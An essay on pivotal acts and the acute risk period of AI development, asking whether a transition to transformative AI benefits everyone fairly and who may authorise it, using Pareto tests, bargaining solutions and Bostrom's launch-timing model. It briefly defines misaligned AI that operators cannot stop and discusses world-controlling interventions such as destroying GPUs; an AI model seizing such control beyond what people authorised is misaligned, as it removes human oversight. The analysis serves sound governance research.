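# Fair and legitimate pivotal transitions to transformative AI: who must benefit, and who may authorise them

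## Transformative AI, the acute risk period and pivotal acts

Some researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence expect that a small group with very capable AI could at some point determine the course of the whole world, and might feel obliged to do so. They call an intervention on that scale a pivotal act. Apart from whether such an act would work, two questions concern everyone outside the group: whether they would benefit from the change on fair terms, and whether someone with the right to approve it had done so.

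### Transformative AI and alignment

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because this definition is based on effects and doesn't require a particular design or level of skill, many fairly narrow systems could in principle meet it together. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Older texts mostly use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that can do roughly the range of intellectual work that people do, which is short of superintelligence.

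The comparison with the industrial revolution understates the speed of the transition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. New weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI and races to seize resources in space might then arrive in quick succession, along with chances to improve people's lives and how they make decisions together. Many of the decisions would be hard to reverse. Parliaments, courts and trade unions had generations to adapt to the industrial revolution, and often adapted badly. They would have much less time to adapt to a transition that took only a few years.

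An AI system is aligned when it reliably pursues what the people in charge of it intend, including in situations that nobody foresaw. A misaligned system pursues something else, and if it is capable enough, its operators may be unable to stop it. This definition does not specify whose intentions count, so a system that faithfully carries out the wishes of one general or chief executive is aligned even if it harms the rest of the population.

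### The acute risk period

LessWrong's *acute risk period*, a wiki entry on a forum where much of this vocabulary took shape, defines the term most broadly, as the stretch of history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilisation, whether by nuclear war or AI. On this definition, the period lasts until humanity has spread so far across the stars that no single act could kill everyone. For AI alone, a narrower definition is more useful. The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could cause an irreversible catastrophe with advanced AI and nothing reliably prevents it. It can therefore end without humanity leaving Earth, either because nobody is able to build the dangerous system any more or because something dependable stops those who try.

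Writers who expect such a period argue that alignment is difficult and that some developers will get it wrong or will not care. The knowledge and chips needed to build advanced AI spread, so a laboratory that succeeds safely has rivals a few months behind it, and its success does nothing to make them careful. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who argues that if somebody stops Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world, some open-source group will destroy the world a year later. On this view, the danger comes more from the situation than from any one developer, and it lasts until the situation changes.

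MIRI (2017) gave the fullest account of how the acute risk period might end, in a strategy statement published with its fundraising appeal. MIRI started from the outcome it wanted and asked at each step what would most likely have come just before. It argued that a good long-run future requires people to work out what a good future is. Nobody can yet say with confidence, and anyone who hurries to lock in an answer will probably lock in a mistake, so humanity needs a stable period in which to think. The acute risk period must end before that stable period can begin, because people make irreversible decisions badly under severe time pressure.

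To end the danger, some actor needs a technology that can contain it, and MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could do this. MIRI thought the most likely route was a project that used an aligned AI for a small set of concrete scientific and engineering tasks, with no more capability than those tasks required.

This whole chain of reasoning is conditional. MIRI was describing the most likely route to success, without estimating that success was likely, and it thought other routes probable enough to deserve resources. The premises are also open to doubt. Some critics expect commercial pressure to help, because an AI that does what its buyers want is a better product. Since 2023, MIRI has shifted its main effort to persuading the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The older reasoning still matters because it explains why anyone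 came to think that one project might have to act for the whole world.

### Pivotal acts, processes and projects

Definitions usually start from *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment. It defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The word "pivotal" originally covered disasters too, so an AI wiping out humanity also counted as a pivotal event. Researchers lacked a precise word for the good events alone, and by late 2021 they had narrowed the term to good events that secure a win or drastically raise its probability. Earlier texts may use the older sense.

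Arbital calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that people will be tempted to stretch it, because almost any worthy project helps with AI risk indirectly. The entry gives curing cancer as a non-example, because it would do great good but leave the alignment problem unchanged.

The best-known positive example of a pivotal act is an AI of limited scope that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers would get about 27 years to work on alignment for each day their competitors had. They might still fail, but their odds would be much better. Arbital illustrates the threshold for a pivotal act with a deck of cards that is dealt until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, with red for good and black for fatal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 10 to 90 per cent is pivotal, while one that raises it from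 50 to 51 per cent is very welcome but does not qualify.

Critch works with a stricter notion, a single large act sufficient to move humanity off a dangerous path and onto a safer one. Joined to the idea of the acute risk period, that gives the sense in which questions of fairness and permission bite hardest, and three terms follow from it:

- A pivotal act is a single action, usually by one actor with advanced AI, that is large enough to end the acute risk period.
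- A pivotal process is a series of actions by many people and institutions that together have the same effect as a pivotal act.
- A pivotal project is an organised effort to build AI capable of a pivotal act or of leading a pivotal process.

Under the strict definition, creating the fifty fast researchers is only a step towards a pivotal act, because the danger would remain after they were created. Yudkowsky's usual example, an AI that burns all the world's GPUs (the chips used to train AI), would count as a pivotal act if nobody could rebuild the GPUs. He wrote in reply to Critch that he chose this example to be frank that such acts are frightening.

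The definition of a pivotal act does not require violence. *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* points out that if eating ten bananas in a minute could prevent anyone from ever deploying a misaligned AGI, then eating them would be a pivotal act. Pivotal acts are associated with taking over the world because ensuring that no one anywhere builds a misaligned AGI requires a great deal of control over what everyone does, including people who never had anything to do with AI.

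In a pivotal process, several actors share control. Critch's illustration is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices stands ready to disable, by electromagnetic pulse, any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this system alone, it would be carrying out a pivotal act. If several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it in their own territory, that would be a pivotal process, even though the same devices would end up in the same places. The two differ in who acts and who has to agree along the way. Whether a single actor may ever carry out a pivotal act is sharply disputed, and Critch is among those who think it more dangerous than a pivotal process.

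MIRI's description of an "operationally adequate" project is the closest the early literature comes to specifying a pivotal project. Such a project needed strong operational security, secrecy about research, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, a security mindset, enough resources and a heavy emphasis on alignment. It also needed a long enough lead over its rivals to allow time for safety work. In 2017 MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions. The conditions set a high standard for the team's character and competence, but they do not require anyone outside the team to agree.

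Arbital's definition has a similar gap. It measures an act by the total difference it makes to the far future, but the same total could be distributed in almost any way. One item on its list of possible pivotal acts is an AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, in the best case with only "acceptable amounts of collateral damage". The entry does not specify who would bear the damage or who would judge it acceptable.

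### Where AI development stood in late 2026

Three American companies were in front. *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* (2026), a Russian-language news report, gives their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent rating of AI models: 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. How much of the research AI now does is less certain. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported in September that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, published a study based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*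 (2026), METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. On 10 November Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) noted that Anthropic based this judgement on the models it expects rather than on what it had observed in current ones. People still direct the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.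 OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

These figures deserve some caution because they describe one company, and METR acknowledged that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks. Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. One year of faster progress is weak evidence that it will compound, but it makes the question of who decides less remote than it was when MIRI wrote.

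For now the companies decide. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its alignment work. He wrote that no AI system can yet build its successor, though this could soon change. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone will judge when the work is good enough. A six-week delay is far from a pivotal act, but it matters more than it would in most industries because the leads are short. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, a Romanian news account, reports that often only a few months separate the main American developers, and that Anthropic puts its own lead over the large Chinese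 developers at six to twelve months.

### Benefit and approval

Any pivotal transition, whether by act or by process, raises the questions of whether it benefits everyone fairly and who had the right to approve it. The second question is about legitimacy, the right to make and enforce a decision for others. A person may lack that right even when the decision is a good one.

A pivotal act can benefit everyone without public authorisation. Suppose a company's AI finds a way to disable, in one night, every data centre where someone is training a dangerous system, and the company uses it. The company compensates the owners in full and shares the later profits equally among everyone in the world. Everyone alive ends up safer and richer than they would otherwise have been, but no parliament, court or electorate heard of the plan until the next morning.

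Suppose instead that the world's states take the same step by treaty. All of them have ratified it, and it provides for decisions by majority vote. A majority votes to close the data centres without compensation. Ninety-nine percent of people gain. The rest live in a small country that relied on data centres for its income, voted against the closure, and is now poor.

The company's project helped everyone, but nobody had approved it. The treaty project had approval but ruined a minority. Compensating the small country would fix the problem with the treaty project, but even if the company doubled its payments to everyone, it would still have acted without permission.

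## When a transition leaves everyone better off

A treaty that closed data centres could make 99 per cent of people richer but ruin a small country whose economy depended on the centres. Judged by total income, the treaty would be a success. Welfare economics also has a stricter standard, under which ruining that country is enough to rule the treaty out. Several writers on AI have adopted this standard or something close to it.

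### Pareto improvements and the Kaldor-Hicks test

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, relative to a stated baseline, which is the course of events the change is compared with. Let u_i(P) be person i's welfare under plan P, and u_i(S) their welfare under baseline S. Then P is a Pareto improvement over S if u_i(P) ≥ u_i(S) for every person i, and u_j(P) > u_j(S) for at least one person j.

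This only describes a change. The Pareto principle adds that society ought to rank such changes as better. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) states the principle in a strong and a weak form. Under the strong form, a change is good if somebody gains and nobody loses. The weak form covers only changes in which everyone gains, so anyone who accepts the strong form must also accept the weak one. Few people object to either, but most real decisions leave somebody worse off, and then neither form applies.

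A person's welfare can depend on what others have as well as on their own goods. *Economics cannot isolate itself from political theory* (2017) defines a Pareto improvement over whole allocations, so people can consider what everyone else receives when judging whether they are better off. This matters more for AI than for, say, a tariff reform. Someone whose income rises by a tenth still has good reason to feel worse off if a neighbour acquires a private army.

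A Pareto improvement also differs from Pareto efficiency. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) calls an outcome inefficient if it is Pareto inferior to another possible outcome, as when people waste resources or forgo a deal that would have helped them all. Even if the transition made nearly everyone worse off, a world in which one company owns everything could be efficient in this sense, because nobody else could gain without the company losing something.

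The Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, is much easier to pass. A change passes if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do compensate them. Governments apply something like this test whenever they approve a motorway because its benefits exceed its costs. The usual defence is that people who lose from one motorway gain from the next, so nearly everyone comes out ahead over many decisions. That defence does not apply to a pivotal transition, which happens once and may determine who has the power to pay or withhold compensation afterwards.

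### Versions proposed for AI

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed an early version of this idea for AI. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk in London, Drexler (2018) recommended aiming at futures that would be "strongly approximately preferred by more or less everyone". His 2024 article of the same name described the goal more exactly, as outcomes where "(almost) everyone is better off, and (almost) no one is worse off" compared with the current state of the world.

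Drexler thinks growth makes this achievable. Suppose two parties each hold half a unit of resources. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one party takes 90 per cent of it, the other drops from 0.5 to 0.15. If the total grows a thousandfold and one party again takes 90 per cent, the other has 100 units, 200 times what it started with. Drexler measures welfare by the logarithm of resources. On that scale, an equal share of the thousandfold total is a gain of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and taking 90 per cent instead of half adds only another 0.6. A party that risks war to get the extra 0.6 also risks losing the 6.9.

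That is a good argument that a Pareto improvement is possible, but a weaker one that it will happen, because a party strong enough to take 99.99 per cent would leave the other with 0.1 units, less than it had before. Drexler concedes that the value people place on power over others remains a problem despite growth.

Friederich (2023) writes in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* that, from the perspective of liberal democracies, a good transition ends in an arrangement where AGI systems help to cover basic needs and raise human welfare, "respect human and civil rights, and integrate well with democratic structures". Unlike a Pareto test, this standard sets conditions for society as a whole and doesn't compare each person's position before and after. A person could lose a tenth of their income in a transition that met all of Friederich's conditions. A benevolent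 dictator whose AI doubled everyone's income would pass a Pareto test for income but fail Friederich's standard, because it requires democratic structures.

Friederich has a reason for caring about the arrangement more than the first round of gains. An AGI that does whatever its operators want is dangerous for as long as it exists, because the operators may change their minds or other people may replace them. He thinks that luck with good operators would almost certainly run out. If the chance of serious abuse were 2 per cent a year, to pick a number, it would come to 64 per cent over fifty years. So a gain that looks universal in the first year could be a loss over a lifetime, and a Pareto test has to count that risk. (He proposes institutions to deal with it, which are a separate matter.)

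David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, has proposed a criterion he calls neorealist. Under it, a strategy is good if it is a strong Pareto improvement over the default for a sufficient coalition of the people who make the strategically important decisions about AI. A sufficient coalition is roughly a weighted majority, enough to carry the strategy out. Each decision-maker's actual preferences, corrected for information they could feasibly have had, determine what counts as an improvement. Dalrymple thinks people would agree to a strategy that met this criterion, whereas one that failed it would need unrealistic victories in governance. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* expresses a similar hope for coalitions of humans and AIs that can efficiently reach Pareto-improving agreements. In both cases, an agreement can benefit every member of the coalition and leave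 people outside it worse off.

### An example with three citizens

Take a society of three citizens, A, B and C, in which C owns the AI companies. The numbers stand for lifetime welfare, a catastrophe leaves everyone with 0, and welfare can move from one person to another without loss.

| Course of events | Welfare if it goes well (A, B, C) | Chance of catastrophe | Expected welfare (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
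| No advanced AI | 10, 10, 10 | none | 10, 10, 10 |
| Uncontrolled race | 10, 10, 30 | 20% | 8, 8, 24 |
| The plan | 13, 9, 28 | 5% | 12.35, 8.55, 26.6 |
| The plan, with 2 units moved from C to B | 13, 11, 26 | 5% | 12.35, 10.45, 24.7 |

All three expect to do better under the plan than in the race, but B expects 8.55 under the plan and 10 in a world without advanced AI. If C transfers 2 units to B, everyone does better under the plan than in either alternative. The transfer has to be between about 1.53 and 2.73 units. A smaller one would leave B worse off than without advanced AI, and a larger one would leave C worse off than in the race. These limits don't settle which transfer within the range is fair.

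The plan and the race each produce 50 units of welfare if they go well, so the plan's whole gain comes from cutting the risk of catastrophe. C gives up 2 units in the original plan, and 4 in the amended one, in exchange for a better chance of surviving to receive the rest.

Both the original plan and the race pass the Kaldor-Hicks test against no AI. Under the plan, C expects to gain 16.6 units and could easily cover B's loss of 1.45. In the race, C expects to gain 14 units while A and B each expect to lose 2. C could promise to raise A and B to 12.5 each if all went well, which would restore their expected 10 and still leave C expecting 20. The test is close to useless for decisions of this size, because the race counts as an improvement even if C never makes that promise, despite a one-in-five chance of catastrophe for everybody.

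Suppose C, as the owner of the companies, is the only decision-maker who matters strategically. C proposes a harsher plan that gives 7, 7 and 34 if it goes well, again with a 5 per cent risk. C's expected welfare is 32.3, far above the race's 24, so the plan passes Dalrymple's test. A and B each expect 6.65, which is less than they would get in the race and much less than they would get without AI. Dalrymple could answer that C's real preferences may include some concern for A and B, or that governments answerable to them would be in the coalition. Both may be true, but A and B would then depend on C's kindness or their governments' influence, and the test guarantees neither.

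The amended plan may also fail to leave everyone better off, because B may care about C's lead. Suppose B's welfare falls by 0.1 for every unit by which C is ahead. Under the amended plan, C leads by 15 units if all goes well, so B ends up with 9.5 instead of 11 and is worse off than in a world where all three had 10. Larger transfers would fix that, but C would then prefer the race.

### Choosing the baseline

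The case for using the race as the baseline is that the race is what would happen without the plan. If nobody can prevent advanced AI, a world without it is not one of B's options, so B should accept the plan if it is better than the race, even if it is worse than a world without AI.

The people who run the race help to set this baseline, which is its weakness. Suppose competition between C's companies becomes so reckless that the risk of catastrophe rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The race is now worth 5, 5 and 15 units to A, B and C. A plan that gives A and B 6 units each now leaves them better off than the race would, although it offers them no more than before. A developer could therefore earn credit for removing a danger it had created, and a dangerous enough race would justify almost any plan.

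A baseline of a world without advanced AI is harder to manipulate, but also harder to estimate. The figure of 10 is a guess about decades of history that will not happen, and it may be too high. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the path without superintelligence is not safe either. On that path 170,000 people die every day, and other technologies may add to the danger. The baseline should include those deaths, as well as whatever medicine would achieve without superintelligence.

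Drexler's baseline is the current state, which is the easiest to measure but ignores how people's lives would have changed anyway. If incomes would have doubled in thirty years without AI, a plan that raised them by half over that time would look like an improvement on today but leave people poorer than they would have been without AI.

It is sensible to compare a plan with both the race and a world without advanced AI. People have reason to prefer the plan to the race they face if it passes the first test, and if it also passes the second, nobody is left worse off by a technology they never asked for. A plan that passes only the first may still be the best one available, but its backers should then say that it only limits the damage and that B bears some of the harm.

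### Before and after the outcome is known

The expected values in the table are ex ante, which means they measure people's prospects before anyone knows how the plan turns out. An ex post assessment is based on what actually happens to them. If the catastrophe happens, all three citizens end up with 0, so the amended plan leaves each of them worse off than they would be with 10, 10, 10.

An ex post test against the race is even harder to pass. If the plan succeeds and the race would have succeeded too, C has 26 units instead of 30. No redesign can avoid this sort of result, because the plan and the race both yield 50 units when they succeed, so any gain for one citizen over the race is a loss for another. A requirement that nobody ever turn out worse off would therefore rule out the plan however small its risk. It would also rule out most insurance, since a homeowner whose house never burns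 down is worse off by the amount of the premiums.

So the ex ante test is the usable one, but it is unclear whose probabilities it should use. If the amended plan's true risk is above 9.1 per cent, B would do better without AI. The limit is 23 per cent for A and 61.5 per cent for C. Those who stand to gain most from the plan can accept the most risk, and in practice they are also likely to employ the people who estimate it, so B has good reason to want an independent estimate.

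Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found a related gap. In his model, accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, but selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept even higher risks. His worrying conclusion was that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the overall risk.

### Bostrom on when the risk is worth taking

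Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start this debate, has made the fullest attempt to analyse such a gamble for people now alive, setting aside future generations. He compares people now alive to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. He considers this more apt than critics' comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette.

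In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence is launched successfully, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately with a probability x of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x must be below about 97 per cent.

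That figure is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year life expectancy. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. The limit also depends on how much people value distant years. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, which Bostrom calls medium, the same model gives a limit of about 44 per cent, or 72 per cent if life after the launch is also twice as good. Even these lower limits are enormous risks by the standards of any other technology.

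Nobody has to choose between launching now and never, so he goes on to ask how long to wait. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe today, and let safety research reduce it continuously at rate r. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Each year of waiting makes the launch safer and kills some of the people who hoped to benefit. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes at

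t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or at once if that is not a positive number. Say research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With a 5 per cent risk today, the model recommends an immediate launch. With 20 per cent it recommends waiting about eight months, and with 50 per cent a little over nine years. In either of the last two cases the risk at launch is about 19 per cent, because at that point another year of safety research saves no more life than the year of waiting costs.

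Bostrom adds many complications, including risk aversion, safety tests and a burst of fast progress once researchers have the finished system to work on. In most versions of the model, short delays are best, and in many it is best to pause for months or a few years between building the system and deploying it. If an anti-ageing treatment arrived without superintelligence, waiting decades for a safer launch could become worthwhile. He does not estimate how likely that is.

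The model calculates the best launch date for the population as a whole, which may not be a Pareto improvement. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Suppose a successful launch adds 20 years to everyone's life, but the launch has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone. The average person's remaining life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42. An old person's rises from 10 years to 21, but a young person's falls from 60 to 56, and the old cannot compensate the young in years of life. With the 1,400-year figure, both groups gain, so whether the launch is a Pareto improvement even ex ante depends on how much life extension one expects. Bostrom and colleagues noted in 2018 that, for people who care a lot about their own survival, the appeal of a path to superintelligence may depend on whether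 it arrives in time to save them.

Bostrom claims less than the 97 per cent figure suggests. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* disclaims any policy recommendation, and in the forum discussion of the paper he wrote that he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct stance. Another critic said that society should not base its decisions on the analysis. Bostrom replied that societies usually decide on a far narrower basis, since voters and governments care relatively little even about living people in other countries. He may well be right about how governments behave, but that does not justify doing the same.

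### Whether expected gains can justify a risk of death

Many people will object that nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death merely because those others gain on average. Even a person who would gain from the gamble, they would say, is entitled to refuse it.

Defenders of such gambles can answer that everyone imposes risks of death on others. Driving to work endangers pedestrians a little, and a rule against all such risks would forbid most of ordinary life. This is a decisive objection to an absolute rule, but it does not help much to justify pivotal projects. Pedestrians also benefit from roads, the risk to each of them is tiny, and the law limits how people drive. If a pivotal project killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, about as many as now die from all causes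 in six and a half years.

A better reply is that people will also die if we hold back. Bostrom writes that one could equally maintain that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies. How much this counts depends on whether letting people die of old age is as bad as killing them. Doctors do not treat the two as equal. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, even to add years to the patient's life, and a surgeon who respects the refusal has not killed anyone. Bostrom's own analogy weakens the reply, because the patient in it decides for himself whether to have the operation.

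One could still argue that everyone would accept the gamble if they understood it. This is plausible for A and C in the example, but for B it depends on a few percentage points of disputed risk. Even a correct prediction that people would agree does not mean they have agreed. Expected gains for everyone are a good reason to ask people to accept the risk, and without such gains they have good reason to refuse.

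### People who lose first and gain later

A plan may raise everyone's welfare over a lifetime and still make some people worse off for years. Without AI, B has 3, 3 and 4 units of welfare in three successive periods of life. Under the amended plan, if it goes well, B has 1, 4 and 6. B's lifetime total rises from 10 to 11, but B is worse off in the first period. If B dies at the end of that period, B will have had 1 unit under the plan instead of 3.

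It is better to require that nobody be worse off over their lifetime than that nobody be worse off at any moment, which would rule out every training course and every operation with a painful recovery. But the lifetime test must count the chance that people will die before the later gains arrive, and somebody must have secured those gains. If the gains are only forecast, the people who lose early are bearing losses for everyone else's benefit with no guarantee that they will gain later.

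Young workers are a natural place to look for people made worse off by AI today. A newcomer to an office job learns by doing the simple tasks that employers can hand to AI first, and someone who misses those years may earn less for decades. But a fall in entry-level hiring would not by itself show that AI had made young people worse off, because higher interest rates or a correction after a hiring boom could cause a fall without AI. Comparing young people in jobs exposed to AI with those in other jobs is not enough either, since the gap would also widen if the others were doing unusually well. The baseline for a Pareto test is an estimate of how the same people's careers would have gone without AI, so people who disagree about why hiring fell will also disagree about the baseline.

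*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models the compensation such people would need. AI lowers the wages of workers it can replace, and the government taxes other wages to top theirs up. The smallest tax that achieves a Pareto improvement keeps the replaceable workers' wage exactly at its level on a benchmark date. Three of the model's assumptions matter here. The government chooses the benchmark date and may pick one after firms have begun to adopt AI, which would leave earlier losses uncompensated. Everyone also works the same amount whatever the tax, so the tax does not reduce output. Finally, the subsidy is paid through wages, so it would not reach a graduate whom nobody hires.

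The losers from a transition might also never be compensated. Sterri argues in *AI and the Transition Paradox* that replacing workers weakens the people who would have to demand compensation. In his account, welfare states came out of long struggles in which workers could stop production and elites feared revolution. Workers whom AI has replaced cannot strike, and a government that relies on taxing wages has less money just when they need it. He contrasts this with Steven Pinker's more hopeful view that social spending grows almost inevitably as democracies become richer. The unemployed would still have votes, and Sterri may be too quick to doubt that they would use them together. But his argument is still a serious objection to any plan that compensates the losers only after they have lost their bargaining power. A plan should pay them early, or put the payment into law before the losses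 begin.

### How near to Pareto is near enough

In a world of eight billion people, any transition will leave someone worse off, such as a person who loses a business or a job they liked. A strict Pareto test would therefore forbid every transition, which is presumably why Drexler put "almost" in brackets.

But a transition can be "almost" a Pareto improvement because few people lose or because the losses are small. The treaty that closed the data centres comes very close if we only count how many people lose. The two standards are very different, since a plan that benefited 99.9 per cent of humanity could still destroy the lives of eight million people.

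*The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) examines rules under which society follows the shared interest of all but one of its members. One such rule, which ranks a change as better if everyone except one person gains, also has a logical difficulty, because it can rank every change in a series as an improvement even when the series returns society to where it began. If A, B and C start with 9, 10 and 11 units, moving to 10, 11 and 9 benefits A and B. Moving from there to 11, 9 and 10 benefits A and C. Moving back to 9, 10 and 11 then benefits B and C.

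The other rule treats a change as neutral if it affects only one person. If A, B and C have 10 units each and A loses 5, B and C are unaffected, so the change counts as neutral. The same is true when B then loses 5, and when C does. If each step is neutral, the whole series should be too, yet everyone has lost half of what they had. The paper concludes that such rules conflict with basic requirements of consistency or with the weak Pareto principle.

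Neither result rules out a near-Pareto test for a single transition. The trouble arises when people apply the rule repeatedly, each time using the last outcome as the new baseline. If they keep the original baseline, the series of cuts fails the test because it moves everyone from 10, 10, 10 to 5, 5, 5. A usable near-Pareto test would therefore keep one baseline throughout and limit both how much any person may lose and how many people may lose. The size of the loss matters more, because later payments can compensate a few million people who each end up 1 per cent poorer but cannot compensate a few thousand who die.

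## When the gains are divided fairly

In the example of the three citizens, the plan passes a Pareto test even if C transfers only about 1.53 units, which leaves B no better off than in a world without advanced AI. A company would also pass the test if its AI multiplied the world's income by a hundred and it gave everyone else one extra dollar a year. Most people would call that unfair, even though nobody would be worse off.

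### Two bargaining solutions

Economists study such divisions as bargaining problems. Suppose two countries, North and South, can produce 100 units of welfare by developing AI together. If they reach no bargain, each gets 10 units, which is called its disagreement point. Cooperation therefore creates 80 extra units. A split of 89 for North and 11 for South is a Pareto improvement, but it gives North 79 of the 80 extra units.

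The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known solution in 1950. Let u_N and u_S be what North and South receive, and d_N and d_S their disagreement points. Among the feasible outcomes that leave neither side below its disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximises

(u_N − d_N) × (u_S − d_S).

This product of gains is small whenever either gain is small. If both disagreement points are 10, a split of 89 and 11 gives a product of 79 × 1 = 79, while an even split gives 40 × 40 = 1,600. When utility is linear, so that one side loses exactly what the other gains, each side gets its disagreement point plus half of the surplus, which here is 50 each. If North could get 40 on its own, only 50 units of surplus would remain, and the solution would be 65 for North and 35 for South.

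Nash showed that this is the only rule that wastes none of the gains, treats identical parties identically, does not depend on the scale used to measure each party's welfare, and leaves the parties' choice unchanged if an option they did not choose disappears.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected the last condition and proposed a rival solution in 1975. It gives both sides the same fraction of their maximum gain, which is what each could gain if the other gained nothing. In the two cases above, North and South have equal maximum gains (80 each, then 50 each), so it gives the same answers as Nash's solution. The two solutions can differ if one side can make less use of the gains. Suppose both disagreement points are 10, but South cannot benefit from more than 50 units. South's maximum gain is now 40 and North's is still 80, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives North 63.3 units and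 South 36.7. Nash's solution still gives each side 50, because South can use all 50 units.

In a transition to advanced AI, some parties will have far larger ambitions than others. A government that wants to settle other solar systems could use almost any amount of resources, while a small country may mainly want good hospitals and secure borders. Having modest wants seems a poor reason for the small country to get less, and on this point Nash's solution looks fairer.

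Nash's solution does worse when one side is needy. Suppose North and South are dividing 100 units of money, and both get nothing if they disagree. North's welfare rises in proportion to its money, but South's rises with the square root, because South is poor and the first few units matter most. Nash's solution gives North 66.7 units and South 33.3, because South is more afraid of ending up with nothing. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives South 38.2, which is only a little better. Nash's division is a believable prediction of how a rich and a poor country would bargain, but it is close to the opposite of a fair one.

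### Whether a lead in the race should count

Both solutions take the disagreement points as given. North's 40 units might come from twenty years of research investment, stolen designs, or a willingness to skip safety tests, and North gets 65 in every case.

There are two reasons to consider a lead when dividing the gains. First, a leader that can get 40 alone will reject any agreement that offers it less, so a division that ignores the lead may never take effect. Second, if a lead brought no reward, fewer people would fund the work that produces it, including safety work.

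But a disagreement point depends on what parties can do to each other as well as what each can do for itself. Suppose North can sabotage South's laboratories and reduce South's disagreement point from 10 to 0. The Nash solution then moves from 65 for North and 35 for South to 70 and 30, so North gains five units even if it never carries out the sabotage.

This effect is very large for the three citizens. If failing to agree means a race, A, B and C start from 8, 8 and 24. Nash's solution divides the plan's extra 7.5 units equally, leaving them with 10.5, 10.5 and 26.5. If C were unable to race, so that no agreement meant no advanced AI, all three would start from 10 and end up with about 15.8. The ability to race is worth 10.7 units to C, more than C's entire welfare in a world without AI. C has no reason to accept 15.8 while racing is worth 24, so anyone who wants the more equal division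 first needs a way to stop C from racing.

*Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), a chapter of political philosophy, offers a general account of this problem. It argues that people should have a say in an agreement in proportion to their legitimate stake in it. Free bargaining tends to do the opposite, because whoever would lose least from having no agreement has the most power over its terms. The chapter's examples are Marx's worker, who needs the job more than the employer needs the worker, and climate negotiations, in which the average Bangladeshi has much more to lose than the average American but no corresponding influence.

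An exchange is fair under the chapter's conditions only if the parties have equal access to the relevant information and an equal opportunity to refuse. A bargain between a leading AI developer and the rest of the world would meet neither condition. The developer holds most of the evidence about what its systems can do. Other people can refuse to sign, but a catastrophe would still kill them.

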